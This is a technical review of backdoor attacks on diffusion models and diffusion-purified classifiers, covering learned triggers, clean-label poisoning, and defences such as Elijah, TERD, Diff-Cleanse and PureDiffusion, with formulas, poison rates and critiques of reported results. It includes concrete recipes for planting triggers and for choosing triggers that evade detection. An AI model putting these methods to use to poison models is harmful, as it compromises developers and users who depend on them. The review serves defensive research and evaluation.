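Optimising a trigger against a classifier makes more sense when the classifier is the actual target. Some developers use a diffusion model to clean images before classification. The model adds a little noise to each image, typically less than a tenth of the full noise schedule, and then removes it, which usually removes adversarial perturbations too. *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) presents DIFF2, an attack on this arrangement.

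The trigger r is a faint pattern blended into the image, x_r = (1 − α)x + αr. The attacker wants the classifier f to assign the cleaned image to class t. An exact loss would compare f(D(x_r)) with t, where D stands for the whole cleaning process, and would again need a gradient through many random steps. Li and colleagues avoid this by training the diffusion model to leave triggered images unchanged. If D(x_r) ≈ x_r, then f(D(x_r)) ≈ f(x_r), so the attacker can find the trigger on the classifier alone:

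min over r of Σ L(f(x_r), t).

With r fixed, the attacker then fine-tunes the diffusion model to minimise

‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖² + λ‖ε* − ε_θ(x_{r,t}, t)‖²,

where t is now the step number, x_t and x_{r,t} are noisy versions of the clean and triggered images, and ε and ε* are the added noises. Both terms are the ordinary denoising loss. The second teaches the model to treat the trigger as part of the picture.

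An attacker who can only contribute images can therefore plant this backdoor, but not one whose trigger is in the starting noise. When Li and colleagues only added triggered images to the fine-tuning data, without targeting a particular wrong class, the classifier misclassified 41.5% of triggered images at a poison rate of 0.3% and 79.1% at 2%. With a clean diffusion model, it misclassified 11.6%.

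When the attacker controls training and chooses the class, the results are as follows.

| Data set | ASR, clean model | ASR, backdoored model | Clean accuracy, clean model | Clean accuracy, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.4% | 78.4% | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.8% | 77.2% | 61.1% | 60.1% |
| CelebA | 18.7% | 62.1% | 75.4% | 75.3% |

The backdoored model still removes ordinary attacks. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under a standard adversarial attack fell only from 86.3% to 84.5%. DIFF2 also weakens formal guarantees of robustness. On triggered CIFAR-10 images, the share with a correct label that small changes provably cannot alter fell from 59.8% to 8.7%.

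The attacker doesn't know the victim's classifier, so Li and colleagues optimise the trigger on a surrogate. They describe a single ResNet-18 as the default, but the CIFAR-10 ASR of 78.4% matches their result for three surrogates. With one surrogate, the ASR was 67.5%. Against a vision transformer, the ASR was 10.4%, no better than guessing among ten classes. Adding a transformer to the surrogates raised this to 36.5%.

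Making the classifier more robust, without changing the diffusion model, reduced the ASR to between 8% and 12%, which is consistent with the attack exploiting the classifier. When the attacker used a robust surrogate and a stronger trigger, the ASR partly recovered, to between 20% and 37%.

A fixed patch also worked, with an ASR of 73.8% on CIFAR-10, but clean accuracy fell to 80.6%. The comparison doesn't isolate the trigger's effect, because the patch doesn't fool the classifier by itself. The diffusion model had to turn each patched image into an adversarial one, which is harder than leaving the image unchanged.

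### A clean-label attack on generated training data

*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes another attack on a classifier. A developer with few photographs may use Stable Diffusion, which has no backdoor in this attack, to generate more images. The attacker hides a trigger in some of the generated images, keeps their labels correct, and waits for the developer to train a classifier on them.

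The attacker inserts the trigger during generation, at step 15 of a 50-step DDIM process, by changing the compressed image z_t to

z′ = (1 + w)z_t + b.

To find w and b, the attacker minimises a surrogate classifier's loss for the target class.

Xiang and colleagues state that the multi-step process "does not support gradient backpropagation". They give no experiment or derivation and cite only the paper by Eyring and colleagues on ReNO, the method for one-step generators. But Eyring and colleagues say only that backpropagation through many steps is "non-trivial" and that the gradients can explode or vanish. They also list several methods that do this, including DRaFT, which works with the same model and number of steps (50) that Xiang and colleagues use. The argument therefore supports avoiding backpropagation because it is computationally demanding or unstable, but not because it is impossible.

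Even with a surrogate classifier, the gradient would still have to pass through the long chain of remaining steps. Xiang and colleagues skip these steps when optimising the trigger. They take the network's single guess at the finished image, decode it and give it to the classifier. This shortcut suits their attack better than one that puts the trigger in the starting noise, because their trigger enters when the main shapes are already visible, so a single evaluation of the network with the trigger added produces a recognisable image. To make the poisoned images, they limit the size of the change and run all the remaining steps.

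The average ASR was 71.7% over six small data sets, ranging from 39.9% for 196 types of car to 98.3% for a subset of CIFAR-10. The attacker poisoned 20% of the target class, which was about 2% of all training images in the CIFAR-10 test. The claimed improvement of 46 percentage points is relative to Narcissus, the best earlier attack on average. Narcissus reached only 6.9% on the CIFAR-10 subset, far below the 97.4% that Zeng and colleagues reported on the full data set. The subset has 100 original images per class, and Xiang and colleagues tuned all the earlier attacks to be invisible, so the result may be weak evidence of how Narcissus performs under its usual conditions.

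The evidence for invisibility is stronger than in *UIBDiffusion*, which relies on numerical distances. Twenty people looked at groups of five images and tried to find the poisoned one. They failed 80.2% of the time, almost exactly the 80% expected from random guessing.

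## Triggers optimised through the sampling process

An attacker can also optimise the trigger on the diffusion model itself, by backpropagating the generated image's error through the sampler. Unlike a classifier's loss, this error directly measures how far the output is from the image the attacker wants. In June 2024, Li and colleagues presented an attack of this kind that adjusts the trigger and the model together. TooBad, which Truong and Le presented in June 2026, finishes optimising the trigger on a clean model before changing any weights.

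### Training the trigger and the model together

Li and colleagues treat the attack as a bi-level problem. The weights θ minimise the usual backdoor loss, while the trigger solves

min over δ of ‖S_θ(ε + δ) − y‖², averaged over the noise ε, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ C,

where S_θ is the whole sampling process, y is the target image and C limits the change to each noise value.

The program alternates between optimising the trigger δ and training the model's weights. To update the trigger, it draws new noise ε, runs the sampler from ε + δ, backpropagates the loss through every step, adjusts δ slightly, and clips any value above C to C. After a set number of these updates, it updates the weights once, using the ordinary loss at one random step, without running the sampler.

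To save memory, Li and colleagues use a DDIM sampler with 10 steps for CIFAR-10 and only 3 for CelebA-HQ. An image made in 3 steps is rough, so its gradient only roughly indicates how the trigger affects a finished image. This imprecision matters less because the model learns to respond to the trigger at every noise level and the user can choose a sampler with more steps. The backdoor also worked with DPM-Solver, another fast sampler, with almost the same MSE as in the main test.

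The main experiments trained models from scratch for 400 passes over the data on one Nvidia 3090 graphics card, which took about 3 days for CIFAR-10 and 12 days for CelebA-HQ. The target was the hat for CIFAR-10 and a cat for CelebA-HQ. The limit C was 0.2, while the noise had a standard deviation of 1.

| Data set | Poison rate | FID, clean model | FID, backdoored model | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
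| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 12.80 | 11.76 | 0.0031 |
| CelebA-HQ | 30% | 12.39 | 11.19 | 0.0046 |

Raising the poison rate on CIFAR-10 to 50% reduced the MSE to about 0.000002 but increased FID to 18.31. Li and colleagues call that FID comparable to the clean model's 12.80, which understates the difference.

The size limit had an irregular effect. For the hat, the MSE was 0.0023 with a limit of 0.1, 0.00008 with 0.2, and 0.0011 with 0.3. A looser limit should make the attack easier, so the rise in MSE from 0.2 to 0.3 probably means that results vary a lot between training runs.

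The attack does not require training a model from scratch. Li and colleagues fine-tuned an existing CIFAR-10 model at a poison rate of 10% and reached an MSE of 0.00003 and an FID of 8.22 after 30 passes. They also planted two trigger-target pairs in one model, with MSEs of 0.0044 and 0.000002.

These results show that the combined procedure works, but not how much the trigger search contributes. At the start of training from scratch, the network can't generate images, so the first updates to the trigger follow an almost meaningless gradient. Once the network has learned to respond to the current trigger, the loss is low and provides little gradient for changing it. A comparison with a network trained in the same way on a random trigger of the same size would help measure the search's contribution.

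Li and colleagues also tried varying the trigger from sample to sample, to make it harder for a defender to search for one pattern. The attacker draws a random pattern δ′ from a normal distribution with mean δ and variance 1, then adds it to the noise ε. If the formula is taken literally, the sum has a variance of 2, twice that of ordinary starting noise. With this version, the MSE on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.00002, and the FID was 12.86.

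A defender could then detect the trigger without knowing its pattern. Measured over the 3,072 values of ordinary CIFAR-10 noise, the variance is about 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.03, so a variance of 2 would be unmistakable. The model could use the same difference to recognise the trigger, which might explain the low MSE. The objection would not apply if the program rescaled the sum, but the published formula does not include this step.

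### A trigger for each edited picture

In the inpainting version of the attack, the user masks part of a picture and describes in words what should fill the gap. The trigger is in the part that remains visible. A small neural network g receives the masked picture, the mask and the target, and produces a pattern specific to that picture. The pattern is zero inside the mask, where any other value would look suspicious.

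The attacker wants the hat to appear whatever the user writes. At each step, a text-guided model usually makes one prediction with the text, ε_c, and one without it, ε_∅, and combines them as

(1 − γ)ε_∅ + γε_c,

where γ sets the strength of the text's influence. If the trigger makes the two predictions equal, the combination equals either one of them for any γ, and the text has no effect. Li and colleagues encourage this by leaving the text out of half the training examples. The search for the trigger can then use one prediction per step instead of two.

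Tests of the attack used MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, at 64 × 64 pixels. The search used 5 sampling steps and limited the pattern to 0.04 per pixel value. Fine-tuning took 5 passes over about 10,000 images and about 30 minutes on one Nvidia A6000 card. The MSE from the hat was 0.0069, and FID on pictures without a trigger rose only from 1.00 to 1.01. These FID values are probably so low because much of each picture is unmasked and stays the same.

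The difference between 30 minutes and 3 days is partly due to fine-tuning instead of training from scratch. Placing the trigger in the picture rather than in the starting noise probably helps too.

### Li and colleagues' attack in an independent benchmark

*BackdoorDM* reruns nine attacks and tests four defences under shared settings. For text-to-image models, it uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can read images, to check whether the target appears and whether the rest of the picture still fits the prompt. The table shows the paper's results for triggers in the starting noise on CIFAR-10, with a cat as the target and a poison rate of 10%.

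| Attack | MSE | FID | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 0.020 | 18.21 | 1.1 hours |
| VillanDiffusion | 0.030 | 13.50 | 1.1 hours |
| TrojDiff | 0.070 | 19.71 | 23.1 hours |
| Li and colleagues | 0.095 | 58.19 | 9.1 hours |

The only attack in the table with a learned trigger has the worst MSE and FID. Its MSE is about 3,000 times what Li and colleagues reported for fine-tuning at the same poison rate.

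The benchmark may have trained the model for too short a time. Nine hours is about an eighth of the three days that 400 passes took in the original experiments, or about 50 passes if the graphics cards are similarly fast. A network trained from scratch for so short a time would generate poor images with or without a backdoor. *BackdoorDM* also applied the defence Elijah, which retrains the model, and FID fell by 39 points to about 19. Such a large improvement fits with the model having needed more training.

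It is also unclear which trigger the benchmark used for this attack. Its text describes a grey box, but its settings include a learning rate for the trigger and the size limit of 0.2.

Other attacks also did worse in *BackdoorDM* than in their original papers. On CelebA-HQ, with glasses as the trigger and a cat as the target, BadDiffusion had an MSE of 0.26 at a poison rate of 50%, compared with 0.003 at 20% in its original paper. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence against learned triggers, but it suggests that results from this field are hard to reproduce.

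### How TooBad searches on a clean model

If an attacker adds an arbitrary trigger to the starting noise of a clean model, the model tends to generate unusual images. Some triggers happen to produce images closer to the target than others. Truong and Le search for a trigger that brings the images as close to the target as possible, so that fine-tuning has less to change. They expect this to reduce the number of poisoned examples and the training time needed.

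TooBad keeps the clean model's weights fixed and minimises

L(δ) = average over t and ε of ‖a(t)y + b(t)ε − M(ε + δ, t)‖².

The last term, M(ε + δ, t), is the intermediate image that the sampler reaches at step t when it starts from triggered noise. Together, the other two terms are the target y with the amount of noise that belongs to step t, using the same ε as in the sampler's starting noise. The loss is therefore small if the intermediate images resemble increasingly clean versions of the target.

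The formula measures different things at different steps. At t = 0, a is 1 and b is 0, so it measures only the distance between the target and the finished image, which is the same objective Li and colleagues use for their trigger.

At t = T, the sampler has not yet taken a step, so M returns ε + δ unchanged. For a standard DDPM, a is about 0.006 and b is almost exactly 1. The noise cancels, leaving

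‖0.006y − δ‖²,

which is practically ‖δ‖². At this end of the path, the loss only penalises the trigger's size and contains almost no information about the target.

Since TooBad draws t evenly from the whole range, steps near T pull the trigger towards zero. In the one-pixel example with a deterministic sampler, the trigger that centres the output on y is 2y. The average loss is lowest at about 0.36y, which has the right sign but is less than a fifth of the necessary size.

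In practice, TooBad limits each value of the trigger to 0.15, so for very bright or dark target pixels the limit applies before this shrinkage does. After each update, it also keeps only the largest fifth of the values (614 of 3,072 for CIFAR-10) and sets the rest to zero. Truong and Le add both restrictions so that triggered noise looks like ordinary noise. The search makes 50 updates with 32 noise samples each and needs no training images. The attacker then plants the trigger with VillanDiffusion's method.

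A pattern this faint can still have a noticeable effect if the contributions of its individual values add up. In the one-pixel example, a shift of 0.15 moves the output by only 0.075. But raising a fifth of 3,072 independent noise values by 0.15 raises their average by 0.03, which is 1.7 times that average's standard deviation of 0.018.

Suppose the average noise value determines a picture's overall brightness, brightness follows a normal distribution, and the sampler is deterministic. The typical triggered picture would then be brighter than about 95% of ordinary ones. Fine details vary much less between pictures than overall brightness, so a trigger of the same size would change them less. A search could therefore match the target's broad light and dark areas more easily than its details.

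This calculation makes TooBad's idea plausible but is not evidence that the search achieves it. A direct test would measure how close the clean model's triggered images are to the target before fine-tuning, and the main results don't include this distance.

### TooBad's results

Truong and Le compared TooBad with UIBDiffusion and with VillanDiffusion, which used a stop sign as its trigger. They fine-tuned each CIFAR-10 model for 50 epochs, with the hat as the target, and averaged the attack success rates over three runs.

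| Poison rate | VillanDiffusion | UIBDiffusion | TooBad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| 3% | 3% | 7% | 93% |
| 5% | 38% | 16% | 98% |
| 10% | 96% | 74% | 99% |

A poison rate of 0.2% means only 100 poisoned images. TooBad's advantage is very large at low poison rates but almost disappears against VillanDiffusion at 10%. TooBad has the lower MSE at that rate (0.0023 compared with 0.0043), but its SSIM is worse (0.96 compared with 0.99), so the claim that it is better on every measure is wrong.

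The choice of target matters little. At a poison rate of 0.2%, the attack success rate (ASR) was 66% with a cat as the target and 63% with a stop sign. At 0.5%, the ASR was 83% and 81%, below the abstract's claim of more than 85%. At 5%, it was 99% for both.

TooBad also needed less training. At a poison rate of 5%, it approached a 100% ASR after three to five passes, while the other attacks needed more than 30 to 50.

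Truong and Le's results for UIBDiffusion are hard to reconcile with those of Han and colleagues, who reported a 100% ASR at a 5% poison rate for the same data set and target. In Truong and Le's tests, UIBDiffusion reached only 16% and did worse than VillanDiffusion, reversing the order in the original paper. A stricter definition of success can't fully explain the difference, because the MSE was also much worse, at 0.187. The trigger may have been too weak, since it is unclear how strongly it should appear in the starting noise. If Truong and Le used the faint version from the training images, the model would have found it much harder to detect.

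In attacks on a latent diffusion model on CelebA-HQ, TooBad had an attack success rate of 98% at a poison rate of 5%, compared with 32% for VillanDiffusion and 19% for UIBDiffusion. At a poison rate of 10%, the success rates were 99%, 76% and 71%, respectively.

Score-based models (NCSN) again needed much more poisoned data. TooBad reached an ASR of 69% at a poison rate of 25%, 84% at 30% and 98% at 50%. The other two attacks had an ASR of 0% up to a poison rate of 45%, then reached 70% and 65% at 50%.

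Some of the MSE values in the NCSN results look odd. Between poison rates of 25% and 30%, TooBad's MSE falls from 0.392 to 0.041, although the ASR rises by only 15 points. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an image's MSE can't exceed 1, so the 31% of images that failed at the 25% rate could add at most 0.31 to the average. An MSE of 0.392 would then require the successful images to be far from the target too. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, the failed images alone could account for it.

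#### A problem with the trigger's size

The published settings also conflict with TooBad's highest success rates. If 614 values change by at most 0.15 each, the trigger's total size is at most 3.7. Under the same statistical limit as for UIBDiffusion's trigger, triggered starts can then yield the target hat at a rate at most 94 percentage points higher than ordinary starts. An ASR of 98% would mean that at least 4% of ordinary starts also produce the hat.

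A user who generated 100 pictures would then see about four hats, so the backdoor would not stay hidden for long. Truong and Le report that TooBad's models have better FID than the other attacks' models, which is hard to reconcile with so many unwanted hats. The trigger may be stronger in practice than the settings suggest. Counting the hats in images generated without the trigger would settle the question.

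The conflict is greater for score-based models because their starting noise is much stronger. If that noise had ten times the standard deviation, the same trigger could make a difference of at most about 15 percentage points, far below the reported ASR. The attacker must therefore have scaled up the trigger for these models.

### Which sampler the search used

*TooBad* doesn't specify in its main text which sampler the trigger's gradient passes through. It mentions the stochastic 1,000-step solver only in a sentence about planting the backdoor, and that solver's fresh noise would make it a poor choice for optimising the trigger.

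The loss also suits a deterministic sampler better, because it compares the half-finished image with a noised target that contains the original noise ε. A deterministic sampler preserves much of that noise in the early steps, whereas a stochastic one gradually replaces it. In an ideal 1,000-step DDPM, the correlation between the starting noise and the half-finished image is only about 0.4 after 100 steps and 0.06 after 330. With a stochastic sampler, the loss would therefore compare the image with noise it no longer contains for most values of t.

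The reported times also suggest a shorter sampler. Truong and Le say that the 50 trigger updates take about 5 minutes and the 50 passes of fine-tuning about 2 hours. Fine-tuning processes 50 × 50,000 = 2.5 million images, with one forward and one backward pass each. With a 1,000-step sampler, the search would run for 500 steps on average, for a total of 50 × 32 × 500 = 800,000 evaluations, which would take about 38 minutes at the same speed. A sampler with around 130 steps would fit the reported 5 minutes.

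These estimates are rough because batch size and data loading also affect speed, but they suggest that the search either used a shortened sampler, as Li and colleagues did, or stopped the gradient early. Anyone reproducing TooBad needs to know which, because the choice determines whether the trigger receives a useful gradient.

Truong and Le call the search time negligible, which is true compared with 50 passes of fine-tuning. But their results suggest that TooBad needs only three to five passes, which would take 7 to 12 minutes, so the search would account for roughly a third of the total time. The whole attack would still be much faster than one that takes two hours.

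### The claim to be first

Li and colleagues backpropagated through a DDIM sampler to the trigger two years before TooBad, so Truong and Le are incorrect to describe TooBad as the first method to optimise triggers directly within the diffusion process. *TooBad* cites the earlier paper in a sentence about whether defences can detect triggers, but doesn't compare its method with Li and colleagues' attack.

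TooBad is new in that it completes the search on a clean model, compares images along the whole path rather than only at the end, and limits how many values the trigger may change. Truong and Le also tested much lower poison rates. The lowest rate in Li and colleagues' published tables is 5%, so the tables don't show whether their attack would also work with 100 poisoned images.

At higher poison rates, the older attack looks competitive with TooBad. At 10%, its MSE was 0.00003 after 30 passes of fine-tuning, compared with 0.0023 for TooBad after 50. At 5%, the MSEs were similar, at 0.0031 and 0.0038, although the older attack's model was trained from scratch for much longer. The comparison is unfair to TooBad because the older attack's trigger, with a limit of 0.2 on every value, can be three times as large in total. The samplers may also have differed. A fair test would use the same trigger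 limits and number of poisoned images for both methods.

Another useful test would be to replace TooBad's trigger with a random pattern of the same size and sparsity. VillanDiffusion differs from TooBad in how the trigger looks and how the attacker adds it to the training images, so comparing the two can't isolate the benefit of the search. All the TooBad results here come from Truong and Le themselves, and *BackdoorDM* appeared too early to include the attack.

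### Learned triggers as watermarks and keys

Li and colleagues also tested their inpainting backdoor as a watermark for identifying stolen copies of a model. The owner sends masked images containing the trigger to a suspected service and measures how close the results are to the backdoor's target image, a hat. The owner doesn't need access to the model's weights to do this.

With 50 pictures, the average MSE was 0.022 for the watermarked model and 0.452 for a model without the watermark. With 1,000 pictures, the values were 0.027 and 0.448. The gap is so wide that Li and colleagues suggest a simple threshold of 0.1. A faint trigger makes the thief less likely to notice the test and block it.

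The experiment shows the two models are easy to tell apart, but an ownership dispute would be harder to settle. A thief might fine-tune the model first, and the watermark results don't include this case. In a separate test on an unconditional CIFAR-10 model, the backdoor survived five passes of fine-tuning on clean data, with an MSE of 0.007. The owner also has to show that they planted the trigger and didn't find it afterwards by searching someone else's model. They could do this by depositing the trigger and the target with a third party before releasing the model.

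*GoodDiffusion* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned trigger as a signature that controls access to a model, rather than as a watermark that proves ownership. It protects diffusion bridge models, which turn one image into another, such as a blurred photograph into a sharp one. The protected model works properly only if the input carries a valid signature, and otherwise outputs a fixed warning picture. An ordinary backdoor does the reverse, making the model misbehave when the trigger is present.

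A network g creates a different signature for every input x, and the owner blends it in at a strength of 10%:

x̃ = 0.9x + 0.1g(x).

The owner keeps g on a separate server. A thief who copies the diffusion model from a customer therefore can't produce signatures.

Qin and colleagues train g and the diffusion model together. Half the training examples pair a signed input with the correct output, and the rest pair an unsigned input with the warning picture. Both networks minimise the ordinary denoising loss, so no gradient passes through the sampler. A bridge model's process runs between the input and output images, so the noisy images used in training already depend on the signed input, and one evaluation is enough to give g a useful gradient.

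Qin and colleagues tested four bridge models on CelebA for sharpening blurred faces and enlarging small ones. At most 0.06% of unsigned inputs produced a usable image. The protection reduced quality for authorised users by varying amounts. For enlargement, FID rose from 12.68 to 16.22 in one model and from 13.42 to 28.64 in another.

They also examined why the signature should depend on the input. In their simulation, a thief has the model's weights and some inputs paired with correct outputs, and uses the denoising loss to search for a single pattern that unlocks the model. The table gives the share of images the thief could then generate successfully.

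| Task | Fixed signature | Learned signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarging | 98.5% | 0% |
| Filling gaps | 69.2% | 0% |
| Sharpening | 99.97% | 0.04% |

A fixed signature thus offers almost no protection against someone who has the weights. The learned signatures did much better, but for sharpening the thief still got degraded versions of the right pictures instead of the warning. Images produced with the recovered pattern had an error equivalent to an MSE of about 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.001 with a valid signature and 0.26 without one. The success rate of 0.04% does not reflect this because it counts only images below an error threshold.

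The search was also limited to one pattern for all inputs, which learned signatures are designed to resist. A thief with enough image pairs could instead train their own signature network against the stolen model, which would be a harder test of the lock.

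## Trigger inversion and detection in diffusion models

A defender who has downloaded a suspect diffusion model wants to find a trigger δ that makes the model produce something abnormal. The attacker solves nearly the same problem, but can minimise the distance between the generated image and the target y, which the defender doesn't know. The defender therefore has less information to guide the search than the thief who tried to unlock GoodDiffusion, who had correct outputs.

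Neural Cleanse deals with an unknown target in classifiers by trying every class, but nobody can try every possible image. Defenders of diffusion models instead look for side effects that a backdoor should have whatever its target. They also have an advantage over an attacker who searches for a trigger on a clean model, because a backdoored model has already been trained to respond to its trigger at every noise level. Even a single evaluation of the network may therefore reveal the trigger.

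### Elijah and the first step

An, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Elijah*, use the network's response at the very first step of generation. BadDiffusion trains the network to predict ε + s_t·δ when the trigger is present, and s_t is about 0.5 at the noisiest step. Averaged over many draws of ε, the noise cancels and half the trigger remains. Elijah therefore searches for a pattern τ that minimises

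‖ mean over ε of ε_θ(ε + τ, T) − λτ ‖,

with λ = 0.5 for a DDPM. The search needs no images and doesn't run the sampler.

At a pixel where the trigger has the value 1, the backdoored network's average prediction is 0.5, so the loss is zero. An ideal clean network treats nearly everything at step T as noise, so its average prediction is 1 and the loss is 0.5. This comparison, which is not from the paper, also shows two weaknesses of the method. First, a blank pattern gives a loss of about zero in both models, so the search can end without finding a trigger. Second, when VillanDiffusion plants a backdoor for deterministic samplers, the trigger's weight at step T is about 1, the same as an ideal clean network would give, so this first step contains almost no evidence of the backdoor.

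After the search produces τ, Elijah generates a batch of images from triggered noise and computes two measures. The uniformity score is the average distance between pairs of images, which is small if they all show the same target. Total variation is high for noisy images. If the defender has models backdoored by another attack, they can train a small classifier on these two measures to separate backdoored models from clean ones. With only clean models, the defender sets thresholds that would wrongly flag a small share of them, such as 5%.

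An and colleagues tested 151 clean and 296 backdoored models. Accuracy was 98% for TrojDiff and 100% for BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion.

They also used τ to remove the backdoor, by training the network to treat ε + τ like ordinary noise. After 20 updates the attacker's trigger no longer worked, but a new search found another pattern that still produced the target. A backdoor can thus respond to patterns other than the one the attacker planted. Adding ordinary training on clean images, either real or generated by the model, solved this problem. On average, the attack success rate (ASR) fell by 99% and FID rose by 3%.

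An attacker who knew about Elijah could try to train the model to evade it. An and colleagues tested their defence against this by adding its removal loss to the attack's loss, and the model did not learn the backdoor. They left the trigger unchanged, so the test doesn't cover an attacker who makes the trigger harder to find.

### TERD and the comparison of two noises

Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024) object in *TERD* that Elijah has to guess λ. They describe Elijah's value of 0.5 as a compromise between 1 for BadDiffusion and 0 for TrojDiff. They are right about TrojDiff, which trains the network to predict only the noise. But for BadDiffusion, their own formula gives about 0.5 under the standard noise schedule, so Elijah's value is correct.

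TERD avoids the guess by comparing two draws of noise, ε₁ and ε₂. Let x₁ and x₂ be noisy inputs built from them with the same candidate trigger r. The defender minimises

‖ [ε_θ(x₁, t) − ε₁] − [ε_θ(x₂, t) − ε₂] ‖ − λ‖r‖,

where λ is now a small constant that sets the strength of the second term. In a backdoored model, each bracket contains the trigger's share of the prediction. This share is the same for both noises, so it cancels, however large it is. The second term rewards larger patterns and keeps the search from settling on zero.

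The noisy inputs should also contain the target image, which the defender doesn't have. TERD therefore starts with the noisiest 1% of steps, where the target has almost no weight and random noise can replace it. To refine the trigger, it then runs a 10-step DDIM sampler from the current estimate and uses the result as a guess at the target. The gradient passes through all ten steps, as in the attack by Li and colleagues. The whole search took 11 to 24 minutes on one Nvidia A100, compared with 30 to 54 hours to train the models.

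TERD then tests the recovered pattern rather than the images it produces. For each pixel value in the pattern, it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, to compare noise containing the pattern with ordinary noise. When the trigger only shifts the noise, the divergence for a value r_i is r_i²/2. A high average divergence suggests a trigger that covers the whole image, and a high variance suggests a patch.

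This works only if the search on a clean model ends near zero. Mo and colleagues report that it does, but the formula does not guarantee it. At the noisiest steps, an ideal clean network returns nearly its whole input, so both brackets contain the full pattern r and also cancel. The second term would then make r grow. The reported result therefore depends on how real networks respond to unfamiliar noise.

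In tests with 100 clean and 120 backdoored models, TERD classified every model correctly for all three attacks. It can also check inputs by calculating whether a noise sample is more probable with or without the recovered trigger, and it made no errors on this task either.

Elijah did much worse in the same tests than in its own paper, and it also fell well short of its published accuracy in later tests by Truong and Le. The table gives the share of backdoored models that Elijah detected, followed by the share of clean models it recognised as clean. (Mo and colleagues count clean models as the positives, so their "true positive rate" is the second number.)

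| Attack | Accuracy in Elijah's own paper | Tests by Mo and colleagues | Later tests by Truong and Le |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 100% | 52% / 100% | 89% / 47% |
| TrojDiff | 98% | 100% / 0% | 43% / 87% |
| VillanDiffusion | 100% | 62% / 3% | 12% / 60% |

Against TrojDiff, Elijah flagged every model in one set of tests, including all the clean ones, and missed more than half the backdoored models in the other. The papers used different triggers and set the detection rule using different models, but with gaps this large, a detection rate near 100% is a poor guide to how a defence will perform elsewhere.

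### Diff-Cleanse and the loss of variety

Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diff-Cleanse*, ignore the network's predictions and look only at the finished images. Their search looks for a trigger that makes the images as similar as possible, by minimising

1 − (average similarity between pairs of image embeddings) + λ·(entropy penalty).

The embeddings come from an existing image encoder, so the method can also detect a backdoor that produces varied images of one class, such as the horse images in TrojDiff.

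The entropy penalty is needed because clean models have what Jiang and colleagues call natural triggers, patterns that make the model produce nearly the same image every time, usually random noise or plain black. These images have very high or very low entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values are, so the penalty steers the search away from them. An attacker could presumably evade detection by choosing a blank target, but would gain little from it.

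Diff-Cleanse takes the derivative of this objective from the forward-process formula, which links each pixel of the finished image only to the same pixel of the starting noise. This avoids the gradient through the sampler that the objective seems to require and saves a lot of computation, but it leaves out how the network combines information from different parts of the image.

Diff-Cleanse flags a model if at least half the triggered images form a group with a cosine similarity above 0.9. Jiang and colleagues report nearly 100% accuracy on 177 clean and 196 backdoored models. They also found that removing 1% to 2% of the network's channels typically eliminated the backdoor.

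### PureDiffusion and the later steps

The researchers behind TooBad had earlier designed a defence, PureDiffusion, which Truong and Le (2025), in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, describe. It extends Elijah's idea from the first step to many. The first of its two losses is

average over t and ε of ‖ε_θ(x_t, t) − λ_t δ‖²,

where x_t is the half-finished image that the sampler reaches from ε + δ. For BadDiffusion, the weight λ_t is the same as s_t, so the defender can calculate it from the noise schedule. Other attacks need other weights. A defender who doesn't know them can plant a backdoor of their own in a copy of the model and measure how much of a known trigger appears in the predictions.

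The formula is harder to justify for TrojDiff, where Truong and Le derive a positive weight instead of 0. They also claim the method works for a defender who can't access the model's weights, but the published search uses backpropagation, which requires that access.

The second loss compares two noise samples, much as TERD does. The first loss gave patterns that activated the backdoor more reliably, with an ASR of 93% compared with 73% for the second alone. Because the second gave patterns closer to the original trigger, PureDiffusion uses both losses, one after the other.

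Passing the gradient through at most the first 50 sampling steps limits memory and time. One search takes about 40 seconds on an Nvidia RTX 4090. The search is the same kind of calculation as optimising a trigger through the sampler, but the defender can stop early because a backdoored model shows signs of the trigger long before the image is finished.

PureDiffusion flags a model as backdoored if either of two tests is positive. The first checks whether the recovered trigger makes the images at least five times as similar to each other, and the second uses TERD's divergence. Truong and Le tested the defences on 100 clean and 200 backdoored models, using triggers from the original attacks and "difficult" ones such as warning signs and a larger stop sign. The table shows the share of backdoored models each defence detected.

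| Attack | Triggers | TERD | PureDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | Original | 96% | 100% |
| BadDiffusion | Difficult | 12% | 93% |
| TrojDiff | Original | 93% | 100% |
| TrojDiff | Difficult | 65% | 98% |
| VillanDiffusion | Original | 89% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion | Difficult | 6% | 76% |

All the difficult triggers are ordinary visible pictures, so an attacker doesn't need optimisation to defeat a defence that works well when the trigger is a grey box. Trigger recovery also depends on the target. With the same warning sign as the trigger, TERD recovered a pattern with an attack success rate of 97% when the target was a cat, but 0% when it was a hat.

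Truong and Le also tried triggers limited in size so that they resembled ordinary noise. The divergence test detected only 24% of these models, but the image test detected 97%. The two tests together reportedly detected 97% and wrongly flagged 0.8% of clean models. The 0.8% figure can't follow from the stated rule, which flags a model if either test does. Separately, the tests wrongly flagged 1.8% and 7.1% of clean models, so together they must flag at least 7.1%.

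### When the recovered trigger beats the original

In nearly half of the cases that Truong and Le examined, the trigger that PureDiffusion recovered had a higher ASR than the attacker's own. The attacker chose the original pattern before training and never adjusted it to the finished model. The network may have learned to respond mainly to some parts of the pattern, and a search on the trained network can strengthen those parts. In Elijah, a second trigger worked after a partial repair, which also suggests that the original is only one of many patterns that activate a backdoor.

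Truong and Le used this finding to strengthen attacks, a method they call backdoor amplification. The attacker first plants a backdoor with an ordinary trigger and then uses it as the starting point for PureDiffusion's search. TooBad instead optimises the trigger on a clean model before training.

The strengthened trigger reached an ASR of 100% after 20 training passes, while the original reached only about 90% after 100. The strengthened trigger matched the original's result after 5 passes, which is the basis for the claim that the method makes attacks 20 times faster.

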